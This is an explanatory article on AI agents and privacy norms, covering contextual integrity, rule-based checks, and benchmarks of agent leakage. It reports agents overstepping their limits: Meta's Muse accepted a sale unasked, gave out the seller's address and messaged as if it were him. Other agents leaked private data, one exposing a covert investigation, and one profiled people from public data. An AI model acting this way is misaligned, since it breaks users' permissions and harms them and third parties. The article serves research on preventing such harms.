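# Can AI agents learn privacy norms and regulations on their own?

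## What are privacy norms, and who sets them for AI agents?

A privacy norm is a common expectation about who may share which information about a person, with whom, and under what conditions. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's blood test with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. People mostly absorb such norms without studying them. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, now also have to choose what to share whenever they write an email or fill in a form. So far, people have supplied nearly all the standards for those choices through laws, survey results, settings and lists of sensitive items. Researchers have begun to ask whether agents could work out the standards themselves.

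*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes what happened when Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent, Muse, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse struck a deal without asking him and gave the buyer his home address. When the buyer arrived outside the house late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the sale.

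Muse was able to disclose Robb's pickup address because he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected the agent to his Marketplace profile, which held the address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving the address out. On another item, Muse apparently signalled that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which was a plain failure to follow an instruction. The address is the harder case because no instruction covered it. Robb had given Muse broad permission and had never said that he expected it to check first.

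Muse is a language-model agent, a system in which a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) plans and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after responding to a prompt, an agent runs the model in a loop, so it can take further steps while its user isn't watching. If the buyer had also sent an agent to haggle, the two would have formed a multi-agent system, in which several agents exchange messages, divide work or share an environment.

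### Contextual integrity

Most research on what agents should disclose draws on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article and a 2009 book. The theory holds that an information flow respects privacy when it fits the norms of the social context in which it occurs. Even very sensitive information can therefore be shared without violating privacy. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), a critique of how machine-learning researchers use the theory, gives the example of a patient who tells the emergency services about a medical condition in confidence. But as *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, points out, an agent can violate privacy with accurate data that is available to it by sending that data to the wrong recipient, for the wrong purpose or against the subject's consent.

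"Context" here means a whole sphere of social life, such as health care, schooling or (in Robb's case) second-hand trade between strangers. Each sphere has its own roles, activities and norms, and values that the norms are meant to serve. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu complain that papers on language models tend to use the word to mean only the task at hand.

The theory describes a flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information concerns), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or legal duty). It identifies senders, recipients and subjects by role, such as "doctor" or "buyer", because expectations depend on roles. An analysis that omits any parameter is inconclusive.

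A flow can then take the form of a tuple, an ordered list with one slot for each parameter. With the slots in the order sender, recipient, subject, information type, transmission principle, an unobjectionable version of the keyboard sale looks like this:

(seller's agent, buyer, seller, home address, seller has confirmed the pickup)

Most people who have sold things online would probably accept that flow. The table changes one slot at a time and keeps the other four the same.

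| Parameter changed | New value | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The seller's bank | Inappropriate: the bank holds the address for other purposes |
| Recipient | A rival bidder who lost the sale | Inappropriate: this person has nothing to collect |
| Subject | The seller's sister, whose address it is | Inappropriate: she has no part in the sale |
| Information type | The hours when the house stands empty | Inappropriate: the buyer needs one pickup time |
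| Transmission principle | The buyer asked for it | Inappropriate: the seller never agreed to this visit |

These verdicts are ordinary intuitions about online selling, and a reader may disagree with one of them. The general point is well established. According to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), changing any one of the five parameters can alter the expectation of privacy. The parameters also interact, so nobody can score them separately and add up the results. For example, if the sister has agreed to hand over the keyboard at her own front door, her address becomes the right one to send.

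Muse's disclosure matches the unobjectionable tuple in the first four slots. The disagreement is about the fifth, because the system had standing permission but Robb expected a confirmation for each sale. The subject slot raises a separate problem, since the subject is often someone other than the user. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading a person's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it.

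A norm can be modeled as a function N that takes a tuple and returns a verdict, appropriate or inappropriate. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) uses a similar form. It expresses each norm as a one-sentence template, which declares it unacceptable for a given sender to share a given subject's information with a given recipient by a given transmission principle, and it puts one agent in each of the three roles. The transmission principle in this template is a channel such as "send an email", which is much narrower than consent or confidentiality. The function notation also omits the values that a context serves. In Nissenbaum's theory, those values determine whether a new practice that breaks an old norm is still legitimate.

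### Norms, regulations and preferences

A privacy norm is shared by a community. A privacy regulation is a legally binding rule that a public authority issues and enforces. A privacy preference is what one person wants done with their own information. The three often agree, so it is easy to substitute one for another.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give an example in which regulations, norms and individual preferences differ: a photograph of a stranger on a train. Taking it may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. But if the stranger is a street performer who would love the attention, the one person affected wants the photograph taken, even though the norm is against it. An agent deciding whether to post the picture would get a different answer depending on whether it followed the regulation, the norm or the performer's preference.

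Privacy norms don't always match what the individual wants. US physicians, for example, are legally required to report certain diseases to the authorities. A patient may well see the report as a breach of confidence, but under contextual integrity it is appropriate because it serves the purposes of public health. Norms can also be bad. Nissenbaum, in a passage that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu quote, writes that norms may hold a great deal of wisdom but may also record the "oppressive victories of some interests over others". They also change, so any analysis reflects the norms of a particular time.

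This makes norms hard to learn from evidence. Robb's complaint shows that he wanted to confirm each sale, but not whether sellers in general expect that (a norm) or whether he is more careful than most (a preference). An agent that treated every complaint as a norm would mistake some personal preferences for norms.

### Where agents' standards come from today

Statutes are the most convenient source of privacy norms because they are already written down. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine projects that apply contextual integrity to language models, and several draw on legislation. GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist, two methods for judging whether an information flow is lawful, use statutes such as HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark that many later papers use to test agents, takes its senders, recipients and transmission principles from HIPAA and the US laws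 on education records and financial data.

Surveys and crowdsourcing supply much of the rest. PrivacyLens asked people to fill in the missing information types and subjects in short scenarios. ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark, borrowed a survey method that Nissenbaum had helped design. In another study, eight annotators rated how appropriate each information flow was. Its stated aim was to capture expectations across the population, but eight people is a small sample for that.

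Users supply standards too, as Robb did, knowingly or not, when he tapped "always allow". AirGapAgent, a research system that limits an agent to the data its task requires, follows directives such as sharing as little as possible with third parties. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a module that has the model list the flows in a task by their five parameters and mark each one "allow" or "withhold". It can then apply optional written guidelines, such as keeping phone numbers private. Without them, the verdict comes from the language model itself, which is fairly close to an agent supplying its own standard. But Microsoft measured the module's success on PrivacyLens, so it was still judged by criteria that people wrote.

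Finally, some norms come from researchers' own judgements. For CI-Bench, another benchmark, some of the authors decided which flows were appropriate, and they acknowledged that their labels might not reflect norms. Other projects score responses against a list of sensitive items. *PrivAct* (2026), a method for training agents to protect privacy, follows PrivacyLens in attaching a set of items S_c to each context c. A response r gets the score P(r, c) = 1 if it reveals none of the items in S_c, and 0 otherwise. This definition is clear and easy to automate, but it ignores anything not on the list. An agent can tell a stranger "Yep, I'm here!" without losing points if nobody listed the seller's whereabouts.

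Shvartzshnaider and Duddu conclude that none of the nine projects tests agents against privacy norms as the theory understands them, because all nine use laws or preferences as proxies. They see some value in the work and accept surveys as a starting point, but they also want academics, governments and industry to deliberate over what the norms are. That standard is demanding, and perhaps no dataset could meet it.

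Some of the people who build these systems also say that the systems depend on people to set the norms. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *1-2-3 Check*, divide the job of summarising a meeting among three agents: one extracts the events, one marks each event private or public, and one writes the summary. They acknowledge as a limitation that people must handcraft the checking agent's privacy rules for each field, such as medicine, law or finance, possibly with help from experts. They propose that people develop new benchmarks and define norms for each field, and do not suggest that the agents might learn the rules. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, describe a similar problem in tools that protect what people type into chatbots. They find that tools built on contextual integrity tend to encode fixed norms from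 legal codes, crowdsourcing or the authors' judgement, and then struggle as social expectations change.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of human judgements about agents' responses, criticises earlier training for rewarding agents according to synthetic lists of items and the preferences of other language models, with no grounding in what people think. This complaint and the earlier one can both be true. Even when a model generates the list, someone fixes it before training begins, and an agent that learns to avoid the items on it has not inferred why they are there.

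### Three things "learning a norm" can mean

The claim that an agent learned a privacy norm "autonomously" can mean at least three things, and the keyboard sale gives an example of each.

Inference means using evidence to work out a norm that people already hold, without being told the rule. An agent might read thousands of old conversations between buyers and sellers and notice that sellers give their address only after agreeing on a pickup time. In the notation above, the agent estimates N from examples.

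Extension means applying a norm to a flow that nobody has judged. Suppose the buyer sends a delivery robot, and its operator asks for a live feed from the seller's door camera so that the robot can find the step. No custom covers this yet, so the agent has to find the value of N for this flow without any examples of it.

Formation means that a new norm arises among the agents themselves. If many buying and selling agents traded with one another, they might come to start each negotiation by disclosing the hours their owners are at home. This would be a shared rule of behaviour, but quite possibly no owner would accept it.

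Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A model whose answers match a survey may have inferred the norm or seen the survey in its training data, and in either case the match doesn't show how the model would handle the door camera. An agent can extend a norm without having inferred it, by reasoning from a rule that a person wrote. Agents can also form a norm without relying on a human one. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy in groups of agents, found that an agent was more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose information. This is some evidence that groups change how their members behave, but not that agents can work out what people expect. If anything, it suggests that a group's influence can lead agents away from those expectations.

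It remains an open problem whether an agent can infer a privacy norm from evidence of how people handle information, without anyone stating the norm, and then correctly judge an information flow that has no precedent. Checking that judgment may be as hard as producing it. Researchers can check an agent's judgment of a familiar flow against a statute or a survey, but for an unprecedented flow, someone must first decide what the right answer is, which means relying on a human standard again.

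Some researchers doubt that it makes sense for agents to learn privacy norms on their own. Ganesh and colleagues list "context can be learned" among the views they oppose and dismiss it in a sentence, because they think contextual privacy needs institutions and wider social effort as well as technology. This is a reasonable point about who has the authority to settle a norm, but it doesn't establish how much of an existing norm an agent could learn from watching people, which has to be tested by experiment.

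## Why do rule-based checks miss new privacy harms?

A rule-based check compares what an agent is about to do with predefined categories. Such checks are quick, use few resources and are easy to audit, and they can stop a known harm every time. They tend to miss new privacy harms because no existing rule or category describes them.

Before Robb's keyboard sale, someone setting up a rule-based check lists the categories of information that need protection, such as home addresses, phone numbers and bank details, and attaches an action to each. When the selling agent drafts a message, a program identifies the sender, the recipient and the types of information in the draft, and compares them with the list. If the draft contains a home address and the list requires the seller's confirmation for addresses, the program holds the message back. If nothing matches, the program sends the message, so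 it would have let "Yep, I'm here!" through.

### The best case for rules

Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Maris*, built a strong version of this check for multi-agent systems. Agents under Maris can't send each other free text. They fill in forms, whose types and fields the developers settle beforehand. A monitor intercepts every message and tool call before it takes effect, and a parser turns it into a logical statement. The policies are formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language that can express conditions about time. For example, one policy lets an agent text patients only if an agent has looked up the patient data within the past hour:

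outreach at time t ⇒ a patient query at some time t′, where t − 3600 ≤ t′ ≤ t (in seconds)

A verification program adds the proposed action to the log of earlier actions and tests whether the combined log violates any formula. If it does, Maris blocks the action, masks the offending fields or logs a warning, depending on the policy.

In one test, Cui and colleagues used a hospital system in which every agent received every message. They treated the epidemiologist agent, which had no need for patients' names and phone numbers, as compromised and ran 20 tasks. Without Maris, patient data reached that agent in 80% of tasks when it only listened, and in 75% when it also tried to trick the other agents into sending data. With Maris, both figures fell to 0% and the system still completed every task. The checks took about 5% of the running time.

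In *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), a deterministic program called the gate, rather than the language model, decides who can see an organisation's documents. The gate sits between the model and the document store. It uses six inputs: the requester's role, the context in which that role applies, the people they are assigned to, and the document's permitted roles, sensitivity level and subject. A nurse gets a patient's chart only if nurses may read that chart and this nurse is assigned to this patient. The gate never reads the wording of the request, so clever phrasing can't change the outcome. The model never receives refused documents, so it can't leak them. In an invented clinic with 24 requesters and 105 documents, the gate permitted 259 of the 2,520 possible requests and refused the rest, exactly as the written policy required.

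Both systems guarantee that the written policy holds whatever the language model does, but they assume that the policy is right. Thornton and colleagues define correctness relative to the policy and call the policy's quality a separate question. Maris likewise starts from a policy that someone has already specified. A person still had to think of each requirement, though a language model could help translate it from plain English into a formula. In 20 trials on two requirements, the model produced only one faulty formula.

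### Facts that nobody stated

An agent can work out a fact that appears nowhere in the data. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer from these remarks that the blogger is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are a common driving manoeuvre. A filter that looks for ages, sexes and cities would find nothing to remove.

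Rule-based checks can miss privacy harms even when agents exchange structured messages. In the Maris hospital, the form for query results has a field for the number of matching patients, which the policy on names and phone numbers doesn't restrict. Suppose the epidemiologist agent asks for patients aged exactly 97 with a rare disease and gets the answer "1". Anyone who sees that answer and knows a 97-year-old patient of the hospital can probably infer that this patient has the disease.

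Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive it would be for a stranger to obtain different kinds of information. Ratings were lowest for facts that a search engine finds directly, higher for facts inferred from context, and highest for conclusions assembled from several sources. People therefore rated as most invasive the kinds of information that a list of identifiers covers worst. But they disagreed about whether investigating public information is an invasion of privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

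### Harmless facts that add up

Aggregation can reveal private information by combining facts that are harmless separately. In another example from Chen and colleagues, someone posts anonymously about having a first paper accepted at a security conference, and hides the title. In another post, they praise the food near campus, and the platform displays their city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An agent that combines these facts can name the poster, even if the platform and the conference both followed their own disclosure rules.

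Simple arithmetic shows why a list can't keep up. Suppose an agent holds 30 attributes of a person. A list with one rule for each attribute has 30 rules. But any disclosure can include or leave out each attribute, so there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible sets. Taking away the empty set and the 30 single attributes leaves

2³⁰ − 1 − 30 = 1,073,741,793

combinations of two or more. Someone who judged one combination every second, day and night, would need 34 years.

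A rule-maker doesn't need a billion rules. If a birth date and a postcode are dangerous together, one rule against the pair also covers every larger combination that contains both, for a total of 2²⁸, or 268,435,456, combinations. Maris could enforce such a rule even if the two facts went out in separate messages, because it keeps a log. The hard part is knowing which combinations to ban. A committee could review all 435 pairs, but there are also 4,060 triples and 27,405 sets of four. The danger also depends on what else the recipient can find, such as the conference's list of papers, which isn't one of the 30 attributes.

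Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer to measure how much aggregation can reveal, and tested it on 30 consenting researchers, all first authors of papers at a computer-science conference. The agent started with only each person's name and affiliation. In each round, it wrote search queries, scored the results for relevance and novelty, opened the promising pages, and added, corrected or deleted facts in a profile. It then combined information from different sources to draw conclusions, and used the gaps in the profile to plan its next queries. People checked the facts it collected.

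| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues claim over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for less than $3. The GPT-4o version fits that time limit, but it refused to profile 30% of the targets. Academics have unusually large public records, so most people would be harder to profile. The accuracy figures also combine facts that were easy to look up with facts the agent had to piece together. Even so, the agent found several times as many facts as the experts, and a check on any single web page would have found little to flag.

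Disclosures can also build up over time. In *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025) reports that leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries when models had access to stored data. A check that considers each answer separately can pass all 50. *Agents That Know Too Much* finds that, of the mechanisms it surveys, only information-flow control, which labels data and tracks it as it moves, covers both this accumulation and inference across sessions. Information-flow control still needs a source for the labels and for the limits on where labelled data may go.

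Researchers have paid little attention to privacy harms from inference, aggregation or leaks by agents. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and found that fewer than 8% dealt with these problems. In one of their examples, a search agent found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. This seemingly trivial detail matters because many websites use a pet's name as the answer to a security question for recovering a password.

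### Leaks before the final answer

Many checks inspect only what an agent finally sends. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) also examines the earlier steps. In its example, a fictional user named Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The assistant searches her calendar, contacts and email. It finds the manager's address, but also retrieves fertility appointments and emails about IVF that it doesn't need for the task. If the message to the manager doesn't mention the appointments or IVF, a check of that message alone won't detect that the assistant retrieved them.

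Ngong and colleagues wrote 62 such scenarios and ran seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic on them. They recorded every transfer between the user, the agent, its tools and the final recipient, and described each by the five parameters of contextual integrity. The final output leaked something in 24% to 40% of scenarios, depending on the model. When they counted every transfer, 82% to 94% of scenarios had at least one violation.

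The higher figures need careful interpretation. Most violations occurred when Emma's request or a tool's response included more information than the task required, and that information passed only between Emma, her own apps and her own assistant. Some people would call this untidy rather than harmful. It becomes harmful if anyone else can see the information, and *Agents That Know Too Much* points out that a logging system, a compromised tool or another agent may be able to.

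A rule-maker could respond by checking every step, as Maris does. AgentSCOPE gives some evidence about how well a keyword list works at those steps. Ngong and colleagues scored the runs with a rule-based check, which searched for keywords that marked unnecessary information, and with an LLM judge, a language model that considered who was sending what to whom in each transfer. For GPT-4.1, the keyword search found violations in 61% of scenarios and the judge in 92%. For GPT-5, it was 53% and 82%. Some of the gap may come from the judge's mistakes. Ngong and colleagues' explanation is that the same item can be appropriate in one flow and inappropriate in the next, which a single list of keywords can't express.

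### Harm from use

An agent can also misuse information without disclosing it to anyone. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) studied "skills", the packages of instructions and code that people install to give an assistant new abilities. One skill lets users ask questions about their browsing history. To do this, it copies the whole history into a temporary folder that any program on the computer can read, and never deletes the copy. It also infers what kind of device the person uses, which its description doesn't mention. It sends no data anywhere, so a check on outgoing messages would find nothing wrong.

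SkillPrivus examines a skill without running it. It extracts each operation on personal data (reading, inferring, saving, sending or deleting) and uses a language model to judge whether the operation fits both the skill's stated purpose and the norms for that kind of data. Of 726 public skills, 563 handled personal data and completed the analysis. SkillPrivus flagged at least one potential violation in 307 of them, or 54.5%. It also flagged 24 of the 37 skills in the collection that had passed NVIDIA's security scan. That scan looks for vulnerabilities and malicious code, whereas these skills mostly did their advertised job but handled personal data inappropriately.

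The 54.5% figure is less reliable than it looks. Three human annotators agreed with one another on 83.4% of operations and with SkillPrivus on 83.2%, but raters would often agree by chance because most operations are unobjectionable. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 among the humans and only 0.35 between them and SkillPrivus. Small errors also add up, because the average skill had 39 operations and a single flag was enough to count against it. If SkillPrivus wrongly flagged 2% of harmless operations, independently of one another, a skill with 39 harmless operations would have about a 55% chance of at least one flag.

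The flags also cover more than misuse in the narrow sense. About a third concerned data going to an unexpected recipient, which is ordinary disclosure. Just over half concerned types of data that the skill didn't need for its purpose. The study is better evidence that a security check can miss privacy problems than of how common those problems are.

### Default-allow and default-deny

Every list leaves some flows out, so its author must choose a default for them. A default-allow list names forbidden flows and lets everything else pass, while a default-deny list names permitted flows and blocks everything else. In both cases, the system allows or blocks an unlisted flow without examining it.

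If the delivery robot's operator wants a live feed from the seller's door camera and no rule covers door cameras, a default-allow system streams the video. It misses a new harm if the feed is harmful. A default-deny system refuses, so the keyboard may stay on the step, and the system has blocked a useful flow if the feed is harmless.

Maris rejects any type of message that the developers haven't defined, but within the defined types it allows anything that no policy forbids. Privacy Conductor uses default-deny throughout. A hospital interpreter who needed a patient's discharge note would be refused until someone added interpreters to the list of permitted roles. Privacy Conductor's gate made no wrongful refusals in its test with handwritten labels, but that result was guaranteed, because the same labels determined which refusals counted as wrongful.

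Thornton and colleagues had language models write the labels and compared the results with the original policy. With labels from GPT-5.4, the gate wrongly released documents on only 9 requests, the fewest of any configuration they tried, but it also refused 100 of the 259 requests it should have granted. Labels from GPT-5.4-mini worked better overall, leading to 11 wrongful releases and 26 wrongful refusals, so a cautious gate doesn't have to refuse that many legitimate requests.

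Default-deny also gives less protection against inference and aggregation than it seems to. It blocks unlisted flows but does not restrict what someone can infer from the permitted ones. For example, a billing specialist who is allowed to read a patient's invoices can often guess the diagnosis from the treatments.

### Lists that grow after the fact

Researchers keep trying to fix incomplete lists of privacy harms by writing longer ones. In 2006, *A Taxonomy of Privacy* by the legal scholar Daniel Solove sorted privacy problems into sixteen categories, grouped under collection, processing, dissemination and invasion. The taxonomy is still in use, and Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues adapted it to skills. They dropped four categories that code alone can't reveal and added one, inference, for sensitive facts that software derives about a person.

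*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, by Lee, Yang and colleagues, lists 12 privacy risks connected with AI. One is physiognomy, judging someone's character from their appearance, which image-recognition software has revived. The list comes from 321 documented incidents, so it describes harms that had already happened.

A list for agents came later still, on October 1, 2026, when MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its benchmarks of computing speed, released the first draft of its Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sorts the ways agents can mishandle personal information into 25 risks in five domains, and adds a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm. The draft builds on Solove's work and on frameworks from the US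 standards agency NIST. MLCommons is still collecting comments and hopes to have benchmarks based on the taxonomy in 2027, by which time people will have been using agents for several years.

Some new entries in a longer list may only divide an old category more finely, so the added length doesn't prove that nobody foresaw them. Solove's categories from twenty years ago already included aggregation and "secondary use", which means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. But a program can't match a data flow against "aggregation" as it can against "phone number", because someone still has to specify which combinations of facts cause harm.

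### Broad standards and the judgement they need

Rule-makers can reasonably respond to these problems by writing a standard instead of a list. The best-known standard in privacy law is data minimisation, which means collecting, keeping and disclosing no more data than a stated purpose requires. *SoK (2025)*, a review of data minimisation in machine learning, describes it as a foundational principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and of California's privacy law, and notes that violations have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars.

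A standard like data minimisation covers cases that nobody foresaw. Emma's assistant doesn't need her fertility appointments to report that she is sick, and this is clear even if no one ever listed them as private. The door camera is a harder case. The robot may need to see the step, but probably not the street or the neighbours, and probably not for longer than the delivery takes. A list of categories gives no guidance here, but under data minimisation we can at least ask what the robot needs to see and for how long.

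Data minimisation requires someone to judge what is necessary. Ngong and colleagues had to mark the necessary and unnecessary items in each of their 62 scenarios before they could score anything. Cui and colleagues based one of their hospital policies on data minimisation, but to enforce it they had to turn it into a ban on sending names, phone numbers and patient IDs to two particular agents. The resulting rule missed whatever its writers hadn't thought of. People's judgments also differ. The annotators of the skills disagreed on about one operation in six, despite having the same evidence and instructions.

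"Purpose" can also be stretched, because a developer who describes a skill broadly enough can make almost any use of data look necessary. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues therefore added a fixed rule to their standard. Health data and other legally sensitive categories, passwords, and anything another person has confided must stay on the user's device unless the skill asks for consent. Combining firm rules for known harms with a standard for the rest is probably sensible.

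The standard could still work automatically if a language model could supply the judgement, but Thornton and colleagues found discouraging results. When models labelled the clinic's documents, they chose exactly the right set of permitted roles for between 23% and 80% of them, depending on the model. When the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed from one run to another. Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy. They suggest that a model could draft descriptions of the documents for those people to approve, but they haven't tested this yet.

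The result is narrower than that conclusion. One person's labels served as the right answers, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements, although the inconsistency between runs is a problem either way. More importantly, the models had each document and some general guidance, but no record of who at the clinic normally read what. The experiment shows that a document's contents aren't enough to reveal who should receive it, but it didn't test whether a model could learn this from evidence of how people handle such documents.

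## How well do language models already follow privacy norms?

Language models learn from text in which people confide in one another, complain about gossip and argue over who should have been told what. They could absorb many privacy norms from it before anyone trains them on privacy or gives them a list of rules. When researchers describe a familiar kind of violation and ask whether it is acceptable, strong models nearly always answer no, but the same models commit many of those violations when they act as agents.

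### Measuring what a model has absorbed

Survey researchers measure privacy norms with vignettes, short descriptions of an information flow that people rate for acceptability. *LLM-CI* (Shvartzshnaider, Duddu and Lacalamita, 2024) asked ten language models to rate vignettes from two earlier surveys. In one vignette, a sleep monitor sends its owner's location to the local police if the owner has consented. A script had generated the vignettes by filling a template with every combination of sender, recipient and other parameters, so two vignettes can differ in only one parameter. If a model's rating changes when the recipient is the manufacturer instead of the police, the change in recipient explains the difference. In the notation used earlier, each rating is a sample of the model's own version of N at one tuple.

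The rating can also change when the flow stays the same. A model estimates how likely each next word is from the exact text of the prompt, so if "somewhat acceptable" and "somewhat unacceptable" are almost equally likely, a trivial rewording of the question can change which one it picks. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write ten paraphrases of the question, and counted a rating only if at least half of the answers agreed. A follow-up paper, *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2024), also shuffled the order of the answer options, which changed some ratings too. Most models received 33 prompts for each vignette, covering 11 wordings in 3 orders.

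The majority rule removes noise, but not errors that a model makes consistently. It also discards flows for which a model's answers don't reach a majority, and those may be the ones where an agent most needs guidance.

Some of the surviving ratings look sensible. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rated most data flows from a fitness tracker "somewhat unacceptable". With the owner's consent, most became "somewhat acceptable", except when the recipient was a government intelligence agency. But the models often disagreed. Eight versions of Tulu 2, a family of open models, all agreed on only 241 of the 6,912 vignettes about household devices, or 3.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini agreed on 36%. When asked whether a fitness tracker may, in an emergency, share the times its owner is at home, the smaller Tulu model chose "strongly unacceptable" and the larger one "somewhat acceptable".

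Exact agreement among eight models on a five-point scale is a demanding test, and all ten models are small and now old. But the Tulu versions differ only in size, tuning and compression. If pretraining had given them firm norms, those differences should affect their answers less.

Models' agreement with people was also weak at first. ConfAIde, the 2023 benchmark, compared models' ratings of 98 vignettes with survey answers, and the correlation was low, although GPT-4 came closer than the others. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu later compared seven models with the same human ratings, and most of the models deviated on a large share of the vignettes. Two models had an average deviation near zero, but errors can cancel out in an average.

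### From answering to acting

A model's ratings don't show how it will act when it has access to someone's calendar. ConfAIde included one practical task, writing meeting summaries and action items, but had only 20 cases of it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test built from 493 norms, drawn from US regulations, research on vulnerable groups, and crowdworkers. It includes only norms for which at least two of three annotators agreed that the information flow was privacy-sensitive.

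Each norm appears at three levels:

- **Question.** Is it acceptable for this sender to share this information about this subject with this recipient, by this means?
- **Story.** GPT-4 expanded the question into a short scene, without giveaway words such as "confidential".
- **Agent action.** John asks his agent to email his manager. The agent has already searched his calendar, which shows a lunch with a recruiter. The record stops just before the email, and the tested model has to write it.

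The model answers a question about acceptability at every level. At the last level, another language model also checks whether the finished email reveals the sensitive item. The table shows results for that level when the model gets no special instruction about privacy.

| Model | Judged the flow correctly | Leaked the information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
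| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |

An instruction to protect privacy barely helped, lowering GPT-4's leak rate only to 24.5%. Larger models in the same family answered the questions better but didn't reliably leak less.

The first column should be read with caution. Every flow in the set is a violation, so a model that always answered "No" would score 100%. The question also identifies the one item that matters, whereas an agent has to find it in a calendar full of other items.

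Llama 3 8B's results also make the second column harder to interpret. The model judged fewer than a third of the flows correctly, yet it leaked less than any other model in the table. An agent can leave the recruiter out of an email because it judges the lunch irrelevant or because it writes a poor email, so the omission alone is weak evidence that the agent follows a norm.

### Where agents stand in 2026

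The models in that table are more than two years old, but newer ones still leak private information. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 computer-use agents, which operate ordinary applications for a user, on a benchmark called AgentCIBench. Each of its 117 scenarios fills a workspace with items such as messages, appointments and to-dos, and lists some that the agent's output must include and others that it must leave out.

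The scenarios test for three kinds of mistake: picking up private items that sit next to the ones the agent needs, sending everything when the request is vague, and ignoring who the recipient is. On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required items most often, in 96.6% of scenarios, and also leaked most often, in 98.3%. But an agent can be useful without leaking often. Claude Opus 4.7 included the required items in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in only 13.7%.

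An agent can also avoid leaks by refusing to work. Goel and Gurevych correct for this by dividing the leak rate L by the share of scenarios that the agent attempted, where R is its refusal rate:

L_eng = L / (1 − R)

GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so its corrected rate is 0.188 / 0.581, or about 32%.

Some of the labels are debatable. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, "a quick message with the remaining". Nothing on the list was ticked off, so the agent sent all 12 items, including the vet and the dry-cleaner. The benchmark counts four of them as leaks. Most people would probably have sent Nora only the work items, but the agent followed the request literally.

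Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They made 12 agents by pairing eight models with four agent frameworks, the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools. Each agent completed more than 93% of the tasks. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in another framework, OpenClaw. A gap in the model's knowledge of norms can't explain this difference, because the model was the same in both frameworks.

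Both benchmarks are deliberately hard. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other agents leak, and Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The percentages are useful for comparing agents, but they don't estimate how often an agent leaks in ordinary use.

In a small pilot for *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) gave the OpenClaw agent 39 sequences of related tasks, 240 steps in all, and counted 87 privacy failures. While scheduling a meeting to dismiss an employee, for example, the agent told that employee about a covert investigation. Of the 87 failures, 67 (77%) happened on steps where the agent completed the task, so a user who checked only for completion would have missed them.

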